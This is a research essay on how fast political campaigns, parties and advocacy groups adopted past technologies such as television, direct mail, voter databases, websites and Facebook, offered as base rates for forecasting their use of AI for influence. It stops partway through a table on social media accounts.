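# How quickly political and advocacy organizations adopt AI for influence: base rates from the history of campaign technology

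## The question and what counts as adoption

Over the past century, political campaigns, parties and advocacy groups have taken up one new communication technology after another, from radio and television to email and social media. Since the end of 2022 they have been taking up generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from requests in ordinary language. AI agents, newer products built on the same models, carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching the web, writing files and sending messages, with little supervision. All these technologies are useful for influence, meaning organized effort to change what people believe, how they vote or what officials decide. Some are also useful for deception, and election researchers have been trying to forecast how much to expect and when.

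A forecast of that kind needs estimates of what AI can do and how long organizations will take to use it. That delay can run to years. Twitter, which was free and took minutes to join, opened to the public in August 2006, and the first members of Congress began tweeting in April 2007. When Williams and Gulati (2010) looked up the accounts of the whole House of Representatives in January 2010 for *Communicating with Constituents in 140 Characters or Less*, they could still treat the members who had one as early adopters.

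Forecasters estimate such a delay from a reference class, which is a set of past cases they judge similar enough to the new one. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within that class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that websites took six years to reach half of all campaigns, email took five and online advertising took eight. A forecaster would then start with roughly five to eight years for the next tool, and would go outside that range only if they had a reason to.

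The choice of reference class can matter more than any arithmetic that follows. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that students at one elite college reached 80 percent adoption of generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It also cites a Pew Research Center survey from February 2024, in which 23 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. Part of the gap arises because the student figure is from a later date. Based on when students remembered starting, about 45 percent of the eventual users, or roughly 36 percent of all students, had begun by the end of 2023. That is still well above 23 percent over much the same period, and a congressional campaign full of recent graduates could plausibly resemble either group.

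### The organizations

A candidate's campaign is a temporary organization that hires fast, spends most of what it raises and shuts down after the vote. Parties outlast campaigns and pass tools and data to their candidates. Outside spending groups, such as super PACs in the United States, pay for political advertising independently of the candidates they favor. Advocacy groups press for a cause or policy, often between elections and often by lobbying officials instead of persuading voters. Covert operators run influence campaigns while hiding who is behind them. Some work for governments and others sell their services.

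Most of these organizations use technology through consultants, an arrangement that is not new. The Influence Industry Project's *The History of Industry Mediation in Campaigns* recounts that a few people from commercial advertising were already working in politics in the 1950s, and that in 1960 the Republican National Committee recruited sympathetic advertising executives to form its own advertising firm, Campaign Associates. Such professionals may run the tools, shape the content and frequency of messages, or set the strategy. They can therefore use up-to-date technology for a campaign whose own staff have never touched it.

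### Three thresholds

Adoption means an organization uses a tool in its own work. First use is the earliest documented use by any organization of the kind under study. Majority use begins when half of those organizations use the tool at all. Depth of use is the share of an organization's output, budget or working time that involves the tool.

In a hypothetical state, 100 campaigns each send 100 emails a year, and a company begins selling a program that drafts fundraising emails. One campaign buys it after two months. By the third year, 60 campaigns use it, but 50 of them use it for only two emails each, while the other ten use it for half of their emails. The program has then drafted 600 of that year's 10,000 emails. A journalist could accurately report that campaigns took up the program within two months, that 60 percent of them had adopted it in three years, or that people still wrote 94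 percent of campaign email.

Real records look much like this. The Congressional Research Service found that in autumn 2011, 83 percent of members of Congress had registered with Twitter, and those who had sent an average of 1.24 tweets a day. Use can vary even more between individuals. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer-service agents received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The researchers counted a chat as AI use if the agent used any part of a suggestion. By this generous measure, 17.9 percent of the agents never used the assistant, and 6.2 percent used it in every chat.

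Whether an organization counts as an adopter can depend on how a survey question is worded. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a late 2024 survey of 2,900 companies by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 71 percent applied AI to corporate finance "to some degree" and 41 percent to a moderate or large degree. A majority had therefore adopted AI by the first measure but not by the second.

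Researchers also have to decide whether people who stop using AI still count as adopters. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts a household as an adopter if anyone in it has *ever* visited the ChatGPT site, because browsing data from a home computer can't show whether someone later switched to a phone app or a rival chatbot. That is sensible for households, but it means the number of adopters can never fall. If a researcher applied the same rule to campaigns, a campaign would count as an adopter permanently even if its only use of AI was one intern experimenting for an afternoon in 2023.

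Much of the public argument over whether AI is spreading fast depends on how much use counts as adoption. The polling company Verasight, in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), found that 64 percent of US adults had used an AI tool at least once in the past month. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in 2025, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that such figures miss what matters, which is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 percent of users used these models, which work through a problem before answering, on any given day. Both figures can be right because they measure different kinds of use. Use of the thinking models then jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model for the user,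 so depth of use can rise because of a vendor's decision rather than the users' own.

For misuse, the useful threshold depends on the harm. Releasing a fabricated recording two days before a vote takes only one willing organization, so first use matters most. Flooding a public consultation with comments from invented citizens takes volume, so depth of use among a few operators matters far more than first use. Majority use is a poor guide to either harm, although surveys supply that figure most readily.

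### When to start the clock

An adoption lag runs from a start date to one of these thresholds. The start date could be the day a laboratory demonstrates a technique, the day the public gets access to it, or the day an organization with an ordinary budget can buy a version its staff know how to operate. Narayanan distinguishes similar steps in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. A method such as the large language model comes first, followed by a product such as an AI code editor, early adoption by individuals, and a longer period of adaptation. He describes a big gap between the models and the products.

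The choice of starting date can affect the measured lag more than anything else. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs, in May 2020. It dropped the waiting list for developers in November 2021 and released ChatGPT free to the public a year later. If a campaign manager first used ChatGPT to draft a fundraising email in March 2023, her lag would be 34 months from the paper, 16 months from open access for developers, or four months from the chatbot's release.

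Facebook's adoption lag depends on the start date. Mark Zuckerberg created the site for students in 2004, so a lag measured from then includes a period when most politicians could not have joined. Facebook opened its own section for the midterm elections in September 2006, but The Eagle's *Candidates use Facebook to reach young voters* (2006) reported in August that candidates in Maryland were already creating profiles. Their lag is therefore negative if measured from September 2006.

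The best default starting date is when a tool became available to ordinary buyers, because the developer, not the political organization, is responsible for any earlier delay. For chatbots, that date is November 2022. This default also makes comparison with older technologies fairer, since households and campaigns in the early years of television or the internet often had to wait for prices to fall. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI developers now release each new capability to everyone at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster to people deciding whether to adopt.

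Measuring the lag from public release can cause errors in forecasts of misuse, which often begin from a laboratory result showing that a model can do something alarming. If a forecaster adds that lag to the date of the result, the predicted adoption date will be too early by however long the developer took to release the product. The lag has to be measured from the same event that the forecast starts from. Operators also aren't all ordinary buyers, since a government can pay for things that a county campaign cannot.

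AI poses a further problem because the product keeps changing under one name. An agent that can run a set of social media accounts by itself is a different tool from the ChatGPT of 2022, so it needs its own start date, even in an organization that has used chatbots for years.

### Adoption, full use and results

An organization may adopt a tool without ever using it fully, and even full use may bring no benefit. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) compared when firms acquired three kinds of programming tool with when they deployed them, and called the distance between the acquisition and deployment curves the assimilation gap. The gap was moderate for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages, but very pronounced for CASE tools, which were supposed to automate parts of software engineering. A forecast based on sales alone would probably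 have overestimated how widely CASE tools would be used.

"Mere adoption does not get it done," Swanson writes in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*. His review of the field shows how little researchers agree on the later stages of assimilation. Fichman and Kemerer run from awareness and interest through trial and commitment to limited and then general deployment. Other researchers include business success in the definition, which Swanson thinks confuses use with outcome. In his own account, assimilation ends when people stop noticing the tool and take it for granted. If he is right, surveys can miss AI use where it is deepest. A digital director whose email software proposes every subject line may honestly answer that she does not use AI.

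The gap between adoption and use also appears in politics. Williams and Gulati examined which of the 435 House members had opened a Twitter account, which tweeted often and which attracted followers. Party (Republicans led) and campaign money mattered for all three. A member's age and an urban district helped to explain who opened an account but not who used it heavily, while a large vote share at the last election helped to explain heavy use. The number of tweets a member had sent was only weakly correlated with the number of followers, at 0.315. *The Diffusion of Innovations and Online Campaigns*, Gulati and Williams's study of Facebook use by more than 2,400 House candidates over three elections, found that challengers tended to adopt early, whereas incumbents used the site more extensively. A base rate for opening accounts therefore cannot stand in for a base rate of heavy use, because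 the two describe partly different people.

Results are even harder to measure, because gaining followers doesn't necessarily mean gaining votes. *Explaining Facebook Support in the 2008 Congressional Election Cycle* (Williams and Gulati, 2009) reports that among House candidates in 2008, winners had an average of 420 Facebook supporters and losers 183. But the correlation between supporters and vote share was only about 0.19, and the best predictor of supporters was how much money the campaign had raised. Williams and Gulati conclude that Facebook users were mostly responding to what already made a candidate viable. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about ChatGPT in business. Firms that have it differ greatly in how many employees use it, how intensively and for which tasks, and adopting it quickly does not amount to a quick gain in productivity.

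### Who adopted Facebook in 2006?

For the 2006 midterms, Facebook built a section called "US Politics" with profiles for all the candidates for Congress and for governor. Williams and Gulati, who interviewed Facebook staff, report that each profile began as a template with the candidate's name, the office sought and basic contact details. Facebook sent passwords to the Republican and Democratic national committees, which passed them on to their candidates. Candidates could then log in to post notes, events, photographs and videos. Facebook users could register their support and write comments on a profile even if the candidate never used the password.

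Newspapers at the time sometimes missed this. The Minnesota Daily (2006) wrote that about 1,600 candidates "have registered profiles", as if each had decided to do so. The Indiana Daily Student's *Political pokes* (2006) looked more closely at a few candidates. Senator Evan Bayh supplied the material for his profile and kept it up to date, according to his press secretary. In Indiana's 9th district, volunteers updated the profile of the Republican congressman, Mike Sodrel. His Democratic challenger, Baron Hill, had a profile but had not updated it. The Libertarian in the race said his campaign had looked at Facebook and was unsure how to use it.

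Adoption has to be something the organization does. By that rule, Bayh and Sodrel had adopted Facebook (volunteers count, since they act for the campaign), Hill had not, and the Libertarian was still evaluating it. Supporters' own activity doesn't count. The Daily Cardinal's *Baldwin reaps the benefits of Facebook in House reelection bid* (2006) reported that Representative Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin had more support on the site than any other candidate, but that ranking counted users who had declared for her, which they could have done even if her staff had never logged in. A simple count of profiles would also have made Senator Bayh an early adopter because of a fake profile, which his office asked Facebook to take down in 2005 or earlier.

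The rule for what counts as adoption also affects the trend. The 2006 templates covered practically everyone. In 2008 Facebook changed its system so that a politician had a page only if an official representative created one, and about 72 percent of major-party House candidates had such a page that year. Counting the 2006 templates as adoption would therefore make Facebook use appear to fall during a period when Gulati and Williams found adoption spreading rapidly.

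Today, when a vendor adds an AI writing feature to email software that a campaign already pays for, the campaign has the feature just as Hill had a profile. The campaign becomes an adopter when someone there uses the feature.

### The consultant's proposal

When a political consultant uses a chatbot to draft a proposal to a prospective client, the consulting firm has adopted AI, but not for influence, because the proposal is addressed to a client and meant to win a contract. If the consultant wins the job and uses the same chatbot to draft the client's mailers, the firm is using AI for influence. The consultant would answer yes in both cases to a survey that asks only about using AI at work.

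Counting every use of AI as adoption can be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that total included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of the doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The 12 percent is the relevant figure for someone worried about AI diagnosing patients. Judging how much AI is used to persuade voters requires a similar breakdown for political consultants.

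When a consultant uses AI to produce a campaign's mailers, it seems best to count the consultant as the adopter, because the consultant operates the tool, and to record the campaign's AI-assisted output separately. That output puts the campaign's depth of use above zero even if its staff have never opened a chatbot and do not know that the consultant has. Converting a percentage of consultants into a percentage of campaigns requires knowing who works for whom, because one consultant may serve a dozen campaigns and a small campaign may hire none.

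### Misuse and its disputed edge

Misuse means deceptive or unlawful use, such as fabricated footage meant to pass as real or invented people presented as citizens. Drafting a speech, summarizing a bill or translating a leaflet is not misuse, even for a cause the reader dislikes.

Deception and illegality only partly overlap. American law leaves much false political speech unpunished, so a deceptive advertisement may be legal. An honest automated call in a synthetic voice can break federal telephone law if it reaches a mobile phone without the owner's consent. States also have different rules on synthetic media in campaigns, so the same video can be legal in one state and illegal in another. A count of unlawful uses can therefore change when a legislature changes the law, even if no campaign changes its conduct.

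Deception is a steadier test, but it requires a judgment about what the organization wanted its audience to think. Suppose a candidate uses a clone of his voice to deliver his speech in a language he does not speak. He consented and the words are his, but some voters will think he speaks their language. Or suppose an advocacy group offers its members AI-written letters to Congress, each worded differently so that the office takes them for spontaneous. The letters express the opinions of real people but give a false impression of the effort behind them. Parody is also hard to classify once someone crops off the label. Some critics would even include persuasion that contains no false statements, if software has tailored it closely enough to one person's weaknesses. Reasonable people disagree about all of these cases, so a forecaster does better to count only the clear ones and list the disputed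 ones separately.

Whether AI manipulation of elections counts as adopted also depends on the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this risk, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialized. But in January 2024 a political consultant had arranged for New Hampshire voters to receive a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. Their claim would be false if it were about first use, but it is much harder to refute if it is about whether such deception changed election results.

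## How long television, direct mail and voter data took

American campaigns took up television, direct mail (letters sent to a selected list of people) and voter data at very different speeds. Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign ran television commercials about four years after television caught on with the public. A computer model of the electorate had its first political client in 1960, but such models didn't become a normal part of presidential campaigns until the 2000s.

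The evidence is also stronger for television than for direct mail or voter data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, surveyed stations after each federal election from 1960 to 1972 and added up what they had charged candidates. Nobody kept a comparable count for mail or voter data, so the dates for those come mostly from participants and historians. In the table, "measured" means that someone counted across many campaigns, "documented" means that a record of the particular event survives, and "estimate" means that the date depends on someone's judgment or memory.

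| Tool | Start date | First use | Majority use | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television spots | 1948 (estimate) | 1952 (documented) | Presidential nominees 1952 (documented); House incumbents by 1990 (measured), exact year unknown | 27% of House and 42% of Senate spending in 1992, including radio (measured) |
| Direct-mail fundraising | No clear date | 1952 at the latest (estimate) | Unknown | No separate count |
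| Computer models of voters | Mid-1950s (estimate) | 1960 (documented) | Unknown | Heavy in the 2012 Obama campaign (estimate) |
| National voter databases | No clear date | About 2002 (estimate) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Randomized tests of turnout messages | 1920s (documented) | 2000 (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |

### Television: quick to start, slow to spread

Chester's *Radio, Television and American Politics* (1969) dates the first commercial television stations to July 1941, when the FCC licensed one each for NBC and CBS in New York. World War II then held the industry back, and from September 1948 to April 1952 the FCC froze the building of new stations while engineers worked out how to allocate channels. Chester reports that most people in the business regarded 1948 as the year the public fully accepted television.

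A campaign could buy airtime in 1948, but hardly anyone would have seen its advertisements. According to Diamond and Bates's *The Spot*, the country had fewer than half a million television sets that year, or about one for every eighty households. By 1952 it had nearly 19 million, and television could reach some 40 percent of homes. National networks became possible only with the coast-to-coast link of 1951. Eisenhower's 1952 commercials therefore came eleven years after the first licenses, four years after public acceptance and one year after national service began. The four-year figure fits the rule of counting from when ordinary buyers could get the product, though a campaign manager of the period might reasonably have argued for the one-year figure.

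It is also unclear when a campaign first used television. In 1928 engineers transmitted pictures of Al Smith announcing his presidential candidacy over the fifteen miles from Albany to Schenectady, but this was the engineers' experiment rather than campaign advertising. Harry Truman's 1948 campaign made one short film urging people to vote, and the records don't show whether it ran on television or in cinemas. That same year Rosser Reeves, an advertising man known for hard-sell commercials, urged Truman's opponent, Thomas Dewey, to saturate the most closely contested states with television spots in the last weeks. Dewey thought it undignified. This account comes from Reeves himself, in an interview 35 years later. He believed the spots might have won Dewey the election, which seems doubtful given how few television sets there were. Dewey had changed his mind about television by 1950, when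 he answered voters' questions on air for eighteen hours while running for re-election as governor of New York.

The Eisenhower spots of 1952 were the first real television advertising campaign for a presidential candidate, and they went from idea to broadcast in a few months. That summer a group of Republican oilmen asked Reeves for a slogan, and he told them that Eisenhower needed a strategy instead. Michael Levin, a former colleague of Reeves, wrote a plan for $2 million of short commercials over three weeks, timed too late for the Democrats to reply. Reeves drafted 22 scripts from Eisenhower's speeches. At the studio on September 11, Eisenhower got through them so quickly that Reeves wrote more during the filming. Time reported during the campaign that Eisenhower had filmed 40 spots in an eight-hour day. Reeves's staff then chose tourists at Radio City Music Hall to read the questions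 that Eisenhower had already answered. Twenty-eight of the spots ran in 40 states from mid-October.

No one knows how much the campaign spent on the spots. In *Political Till Mounts*, a report in a broadcasting trade weekly on the eve of the election, Osbon (1952) wrote that one could only estimate the totals. The same issue mentioned a Democratic protest against a purported $2 million Republican spot "blitz". Levin's plan, which the Democrats had obtained and given to reporters in early October, contained the same sum, so the figure may well be a proposed budget that people repeated as spending. Reeves later said that he did not know the true amount, because local Republican organizations borrowed the films and bought their own airtime.

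The Democratic nominee, Adlai Stevenson, also used television. His party spent about $1.5 million on eighteen half-hour slots for speeches, but only $77,000 on airtime for spots. Both major-party nominees had therefore adopted the television spot in its first year, so majority use was immediate in this field of two. They differed in how heavily they used spots, partly because of whom they could hire. When the Democrats sought an agency for 1956, the large ones turned them down, partly for fear of offending Republican clients, and the party eventually settled for a small firm. The Republicans kept their agency from 1952, and their campaign director told party leaders that the 1956 effort would rely heavily on a $2.2 million television campaign, as Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) reported.

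Spot advertisements took longer to displace the televised speech. *Political Broadcasting in 1968* (Alexander, 1970) used the FCC surveys to compare what candidates paid radio and television stations for short announcements and for longer programs. Candidates spent 3 times as much on announcements as on programs in 1962, 4 times as much in 1964, 6 times in 1966 and 10 times in 1968. A forecaster who expected the change to come right after Eisenhower's success would have been right about the direction but more than a decade early.

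### What the spending figures measure

*Free and Reduced-Rate Television Time for Political Candidates* (Cantor, Rutkus and Greely, 1997) collects the FCC's totals for television, which cover federal, state and local candidates in primaries and general elections.

| Election | Television charges, $ million | In 1996 dollars, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10.1 | 53.3 |
| 1962 | 12.5 | 64.9 |
| 1964 | 23.8 | 120.3 |
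| 1966 | 18.9 | 91.3 |
| 1968 | 38.0 | 171.2 |
| 1970 | 31.6 | 127.8 |
| 1972 | 37.2 | 139.7 |

After inflation, campaign spending on television more than tripled between 1960 and 1968. Growth in the number of households with television explains little of the later increase, since 92 percent already had it in 1963 and 95 percent in 1970, according to figures given at a hearing in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Public Service Time for the Legislative Branch* (1970).

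A 1971 law capped what federal candidates could spend on advertising, so the drop from 1968 to 1972 does not show that campaigns had lost interest. The cap applied only to the 1972 election before Congress repealed it. The FCC series then ends, and the usual replacement is an industry estimate from the Television Bureau of Advertising. The Bureau's figures are much lower for the years when both exist. It put spending at $12.0 million in 1970, against the FCC's $31.6 million, and at $24.6 million in 1972, against the FCC's $37.2 million. Joining the two series without accounting for this difference would show a collapse in political television spending that did not happen.

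Spending figures also leave out the airtime that candidates got free. In 1960 Congress suspended the rule requiring broadcasters to offer every candidate equal time, which made the Kennedy–Nixon debates possible. The trade magazine Sponsor (1960) reported that the two parties spent less on television as a result than in 1952 or 1956. Yet radio and television charges across all general-election races rose from $9.8 million in 1956 to about $14 million in 1960. Both can be true, because the smaller races had no televised debates to replace advertising. In 1968, with the rule back in force, the networks gave less than a tenth of the free time they had given in 1960, and the presidential campaigns bought more.

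The safest reading is that broadcasting was the largest item in campaign budgets by the mid-1960s, about sixteen years after the start date, and that nobody can give the year in which television alone became the largest. Alexander calculated that radio and television time made up 17.3 percent of all political spending in 1964 and 19.6 percent in 1968, which confirmed that broadcasting was the largest single cost. With production and promotion added, the 1968 share was about a quarter. The broadcast charges are measured, but the totals he divided them by, $200 million and $300 million, are round estimates. If the true total for 1968 had been $340 million, the share would not have risen from 1964. Television alone made up about 12 percent of spending in 1964 and 13 percent in 1968.

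### Why House campaigns lagged

National party committees put over a third of their presidential spending into radio and television in 1952. House campaigns had not reached that share forty years later. *Does TV Advertising Explain the Rise of Campaign Spending?*, an unfinished working paper by Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, estimates that broadcast spending in the average House race rose from about $49,000 of $318,000 (15 percent) in 1972 to $166,000 of $735,000 (23 percent) in 1992, after adjusting for inflation. Journalists who classified every itemized expense in the candidates' official filings put the 1992 share at 27 percent in House races and 42 percent in Senate races. Cantor and colleagues report that more than a quarter of House incumbents bought no broadcast advertising in 1990.

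Television was a bad purchase for many of these candidates, which explains their choices better than slowness does. Stations charge for their whole audience, and media markets don't follow district boundaries. The Los Angeles market contained 24 entire congressional districts in 1992, so a candidate who advertised in one had to pay to reach voters in the other 23. Reaching 1 percent of the households with television cost over $1,100 in Los Angeles or New York and $32 in the median market.

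Ansolabehere and colleagues treated this accident of geography as a natural experiment. If television were indispensable, candidates in expensive markets would have to raise more money. Advertising cost about 18 times as much in the most expensive fifth of districts as in the cheapest fifth, but total campaign spending was only 10 percent higher. Candidates in the expensive districts bought less television and sent more mail, and incumbents' margins were no different.

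Counting campaigns that sensibly never buy a tool as late adopters makes the tool's spread look slower than it was. House campaigns spent heavily on broadcasting when they had more reason to. In the most competitive House races between 1976 and 1992, it took 41 percent of the budget, close to the 48 percent in competitive Senate races. The gap between presidential and House campaigns therefore reflects price and the closeness of the race as much as any delay in learning about television.

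### Direct mail

Direct mail has no useful start date, because political letters are as old as the postal service. Campaigns later began to choose recipients from a list, ask them for money, and use the replies to improve the next letter. The 1952 Eisenhower campaign may also have been the first to do this. Walter Weintz, who sold subscriptions by mail for *Reader's Digest*, recalled in a memoir that he had sent ten different appeals to separate groups of 10,000 people, and that the one about the Korean War brought in the most.

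Political organizations began using direct mail regularly in the following decade. In 1962 the Republican National Committee began selling $10 memberships by mail, and in 1964 Barry Goldwater's losing presidential campaign attracted hundreds of thousands of small donors. Richard Viguerie, a young conservative fundraiser, then went to the office where campaigns filed their reports and copied by hand the names of about 12,500 of Goldwater's larger contributors. He used that list to start his own mailing firm in 1965. On the left, George McGovern financed much of his 1972 presidential campaign by mail, and the advocacy group Common Cause, founded in 1970, used mail and newspaper advertisements to recruit about 100,000 members in roughly half a year. Small donors became more important to both parties after a 1974 law limited individual gifts to $1,000 per candidate in each election. By the early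 1980s the Republican National Committee had more than a million small donors, many more than the Democrats had.

Permanent organizations gained most from mailing lists because a list can lose money at first and earn it back only over repeated mailings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group rents 100,000 names and spends $30,000 writing to them. If 1.5 percent reply with $15 each, it collects $22,500 and loses $7,500, but it now has the names of 1,500 proven donors. Writing to them costs $450, and if a tenth give $15 again, each new letter nets $1,800. The group breaks even on the fifth. A party or an advocacy group can keep writing for years, but a campaign that begins in the spring and closes in November may not get that far, and if it does, it shuts down just when the list is most valuable.

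No survey seems to show when half of campaigns or advocacy groups were raising money by direct mail. Cantor and colleagues cite a tally for 1992 in which fundraising of all kinds made up 20 percent of Senate campaign spending and 13 percent of House campaign spending, but it does not separate direct mail from dinners and telephone calls.

### Simulmatics and the missing lists

The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, sold the Democrats a computer simulation of the American electorate for the 1960 presidential election. Its researchers, among them the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, gathered 66 old opinion surveys with more than 100,000 interviews. They sorted the respondents into 480 types by traits such as region, sex, race, religion and party (for example, Catholic, Democratic, working-class women in large eastern cities). For each type they recorded opinions on 52 subjects.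 To predict a state's result, the program estimated how many voters of each type lived there and added up their likely votes.

In August the researchers simulated what would happen if Kennedy's Catholicism became the main issue, by having the program move some Protestant Democrats to Nixon and some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. They concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes his religion would cost him, so he had little to lose by confronting the subject openly. Across the northern states, the simulated results correlated with the actual ones at about 0.82, which is high for a model that relied so heavily on polls from earlier elections.

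Kennedy did address his Catholicism in a speech to Protestant ministers that September, but the reports may not have prompted it. His press secretary denied that the campaign had used the computer, and any politician could have seen without one that the issue would persist. The purchase and delivery of the reports are documented, so 1960 is the date of first use by a party. Historians can at most infer that the reports affected the campaign's decisions.

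Voter modelling did not spread steadily after that. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970, and individual-level modelling took hold only after 2000. The lag from first use was forty-odd years, but this is misleading as an adoption rate because for most of that time there was very little to adopt. A party could use the simulation to estimate how a type of voter might react, but not to decide which doors volunteers should knock on, because it contained no names or addresses.

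American counties and towns kept their own voter registration records, many on paper and in incompatible formats. Commercial firms were selling computerized voter lists by the 1980s, but a campaign working across several states still had to collect and clean files from many offices. A 2002 federal law required each state to build a single computerized list by 2006 at the latest. The national parties were assembling their own databases at about the same time. The Republicans were using theirs, Voter Vault, early in the decade. The Democrats' first attempt worked badly, and they replaced it before the 2008 election. The dates for the party databases come from party staff and journalists, and they don't show how many House candidates used the files.

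Eitan Hersh's *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) shows how much campaigns still depended on the data governments chose to record. Some states record a voter's party, and several southern ones record race, which campaigns can use for targeting. Where states don't record this information, campaigns have to guess it. Hersh found that the consumer data featured prominently in press coverage added little. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014), David Nickerson and Todd Rogers similarly rated public records and people's answers to campaign callers as the most valuable information. They also wrote that the use of predictive scores increased dramatically after 2004.

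### From models to experiments

Nickerson and Rogers describe scores that estimate how likely a person is to vote, to support the candidate, and to change in response to a particular message. A campaign can build the first two from past turnout and a large telephone survey. To estimate the third, it runs an experiment in which it sends the message to a random sample of voters, leaves a similar random sample alone, and surveys both. The average difference between the two groups is the effect of the message, and the campaign can then use a model to look for the kinds of people among whom the difference was largest.

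The method was old and cheap. In the 1920s Harold Gosnell, a political scientist in Chicago, sent reminders to some residents and not others and compared their turnout. Interest revived after Alan Gerber and Donald Green tested visits, calls and letters on about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven in 1998. Academics ran that study, so it does not count as adoption by a political organization. In 2000 the NAACP's voter fund had its mail and telephone calls tested in an experiment. In 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, let political scientists randomize where and when some of his television advertising ran.

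Fundraisers were comparing letters in 1952, but turnout experiments took another half century because their results were harder to measure. A fundraiser can judge a letter by the checks that come back. To learn whether a reminder made someone vote, a researcher has to look that person up in the official turnout record afterward, which is practical for thousands of people only once the records are on a computer. The experiments therefore had to wait for the computerized lists, and scores for individual responsiveness had to wait for the experiments, so the delays ran one after another rather than at the same time.

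The supply of skilled staff also limited adoption. Daniel Kreiss's *Prototype Politics* (2016) follows the careers of several hundred technology and data specialists who worked on presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2012, and finds far more of them on the Democratic side. Many later founded firms or joined the party's permanent staff, which kept their knowledge in use between elections. MIT Technology Review's *US election campaign technology from 2008 to 2018, and beyond* (2018) describes the results for Barack Obama's campaigns. In 2008, his supporters could use the campaign's website to organize events and get information about voters in their neighborhoods. By 2012, the campaign was using statistical models to inform its messages, fundraising, canvassing and ad buying.

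### Orca

Mitt Romney's 2002 campaign for governor of Massachusetts was among the first to sort individual voters with commercial data and statistical models. When he ran for president against Obama in 2012, his campaign built Orca, a system for getting out the vote on election day. More than 30,000 volunteers at polling places were to use a website on their phones to mark off each person who had voted. Staff at headquarters in Boston would then see which supporters had not yet voted, and callers could concentrate on them.

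Problems began early in the morning. Some volunteers had passwords that did not work, or lacked the papers they needed to stand inside a polling place. Others searched app stores for the system, which was a web page. It slowed and at times stopped responding, and the staff had never tested it under a full election-day load. Romney's digital director said afterward that it had still recorded millions of votes, but volunteers told reporters they had spent the day unable to report anything.

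Orca was nominally adopted fast, going from plan to national deployment within a single campaign, but many of the campaign's people could not use it. This is close to the assimilation gap that Fichman and Kemerer found in companies. Obama's campaign had a similar failure in 2008, when Houdini, its system for tracking who had voted, broke down on election day. Some of the staff who had seen that failure were still there four years later, and they rehearsed breakdowns before election day. An election-day system gets one full trial every two or four years, and an organization that dissolves after the vote has trouble learning from that trial.

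The 2016 election is a partial exception to this pattern of slow institution-building. Hillary Clinton inherited the Democrats' experience and employed a large team of engineers. Donald Trump's campaign had a small operation, bought ordinary commercial tools and accepted help from employees whom Facebook, Google and Twitter placed in its offices. MIT Technology Review cites an internal Facebook paper that says Trump's campaign tested 5.9 million distinct ads between June and November, while Clinton's tested 66,000. (Trump's digital director claimed an average of 50,000 to 60,000 a day, but Facebook's total implies fewer than 40,000.) Most of these ads were probably small automatic variations, and Facebook's software chose who saw which, so they were not randomized experiments in Gerber and Green's sense. Still, a campaign with few technical staff was testing ads in enormous numbers within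 months, because the company selling the ads already had the lists, the software and much of the expertise.

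## How long websites, social media and online advertising took

Researchers can date campaigns' use of the internet much better than their use of direct mail or voter data, because anyone can look up whether a candidate has a website. Half of House candidates had a website within about six years of the web becoming a consumer product, and half of major-party House candidates had a Facebook page within about two years of Facebook opening to the public. Campaigns moved their advertising money online far more slowly. In 2020, less than a fifth of US political ad spending was online.

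### Websites

The longest series covers all candidates for Congress, including those from minor parties.

| Election | House candidates with a website | Senate candidates with a website |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 16% | 49% |
| 1998 | 35% | 52% |
| 2000 | 55% | 75% |
| 2002 | 61% | 74% |
| 2004 | 74% | 76% |
| 2006 | 79% | 85% |

There is no exact date when an ordinary campaign could first have put up a website, but December 1994, when Netscape released its first browser, is a reasonable starting point. The share of House candidates with websites passed half between the 1998 and 2000 elections, four to six years after that date. The share of Senate candidates with websites was almost half in 1996 and passed half by 1998, a lag of two to four years.

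Minor-party candidates lower these percentages. In 2006, 86 percent of major-party House candidates had a website, compared with 57 percent of minor-party candidates. The average across both groups was 79 percent, so about a quarter of the candidates must have come from minor parties. Leaving them out probably wouldn't change when a majority of candidates first had websites. Even if minor-party candidates were also a quarter of the field in 1998 and none had a website, only 46 percent of major-party candidates would have had one.

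Growth was also uneven. The House figure rose 20 points between 1998 and 2000. At that pace it would have reached 95 percent by 2004, but it reached 74 percent. The Senate figure hardly moved between 2000 and 2004. Only about a third of Senate seats are up at each election, so each count covers mostly different people in different states, and the one-point drop in 2002 doesn't mean that anyone took a site down.

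Basic information became standard on these sites, but interactive features stayed rare. In a review of research on campaign websites, Williams and Gulati noted that the circumstances of a race had come to matter less for whether a campaign had a site, but still affected how sophisticated the site was and whether the campaign used it to mobilize supporters.

### Social media accounts

The social media services that campaigns adopted next were all new. YouTube dates to 2005, and Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center (2012). The ready-made Facebook profiles of that autumn don't count as adoption, so the useful Facebook counts begin in 2008.

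*Do People “Like” Politicians on Facebook?* (Nielsen and Vaccari, 2013) has the fullest count for 2010, covering 224 major-party candidates in the most competitive House districts. The table shows its figures beside the others.

| Service | Date | Who was counted | Share with an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | October 2008 | Major-party House candidates | 72% |
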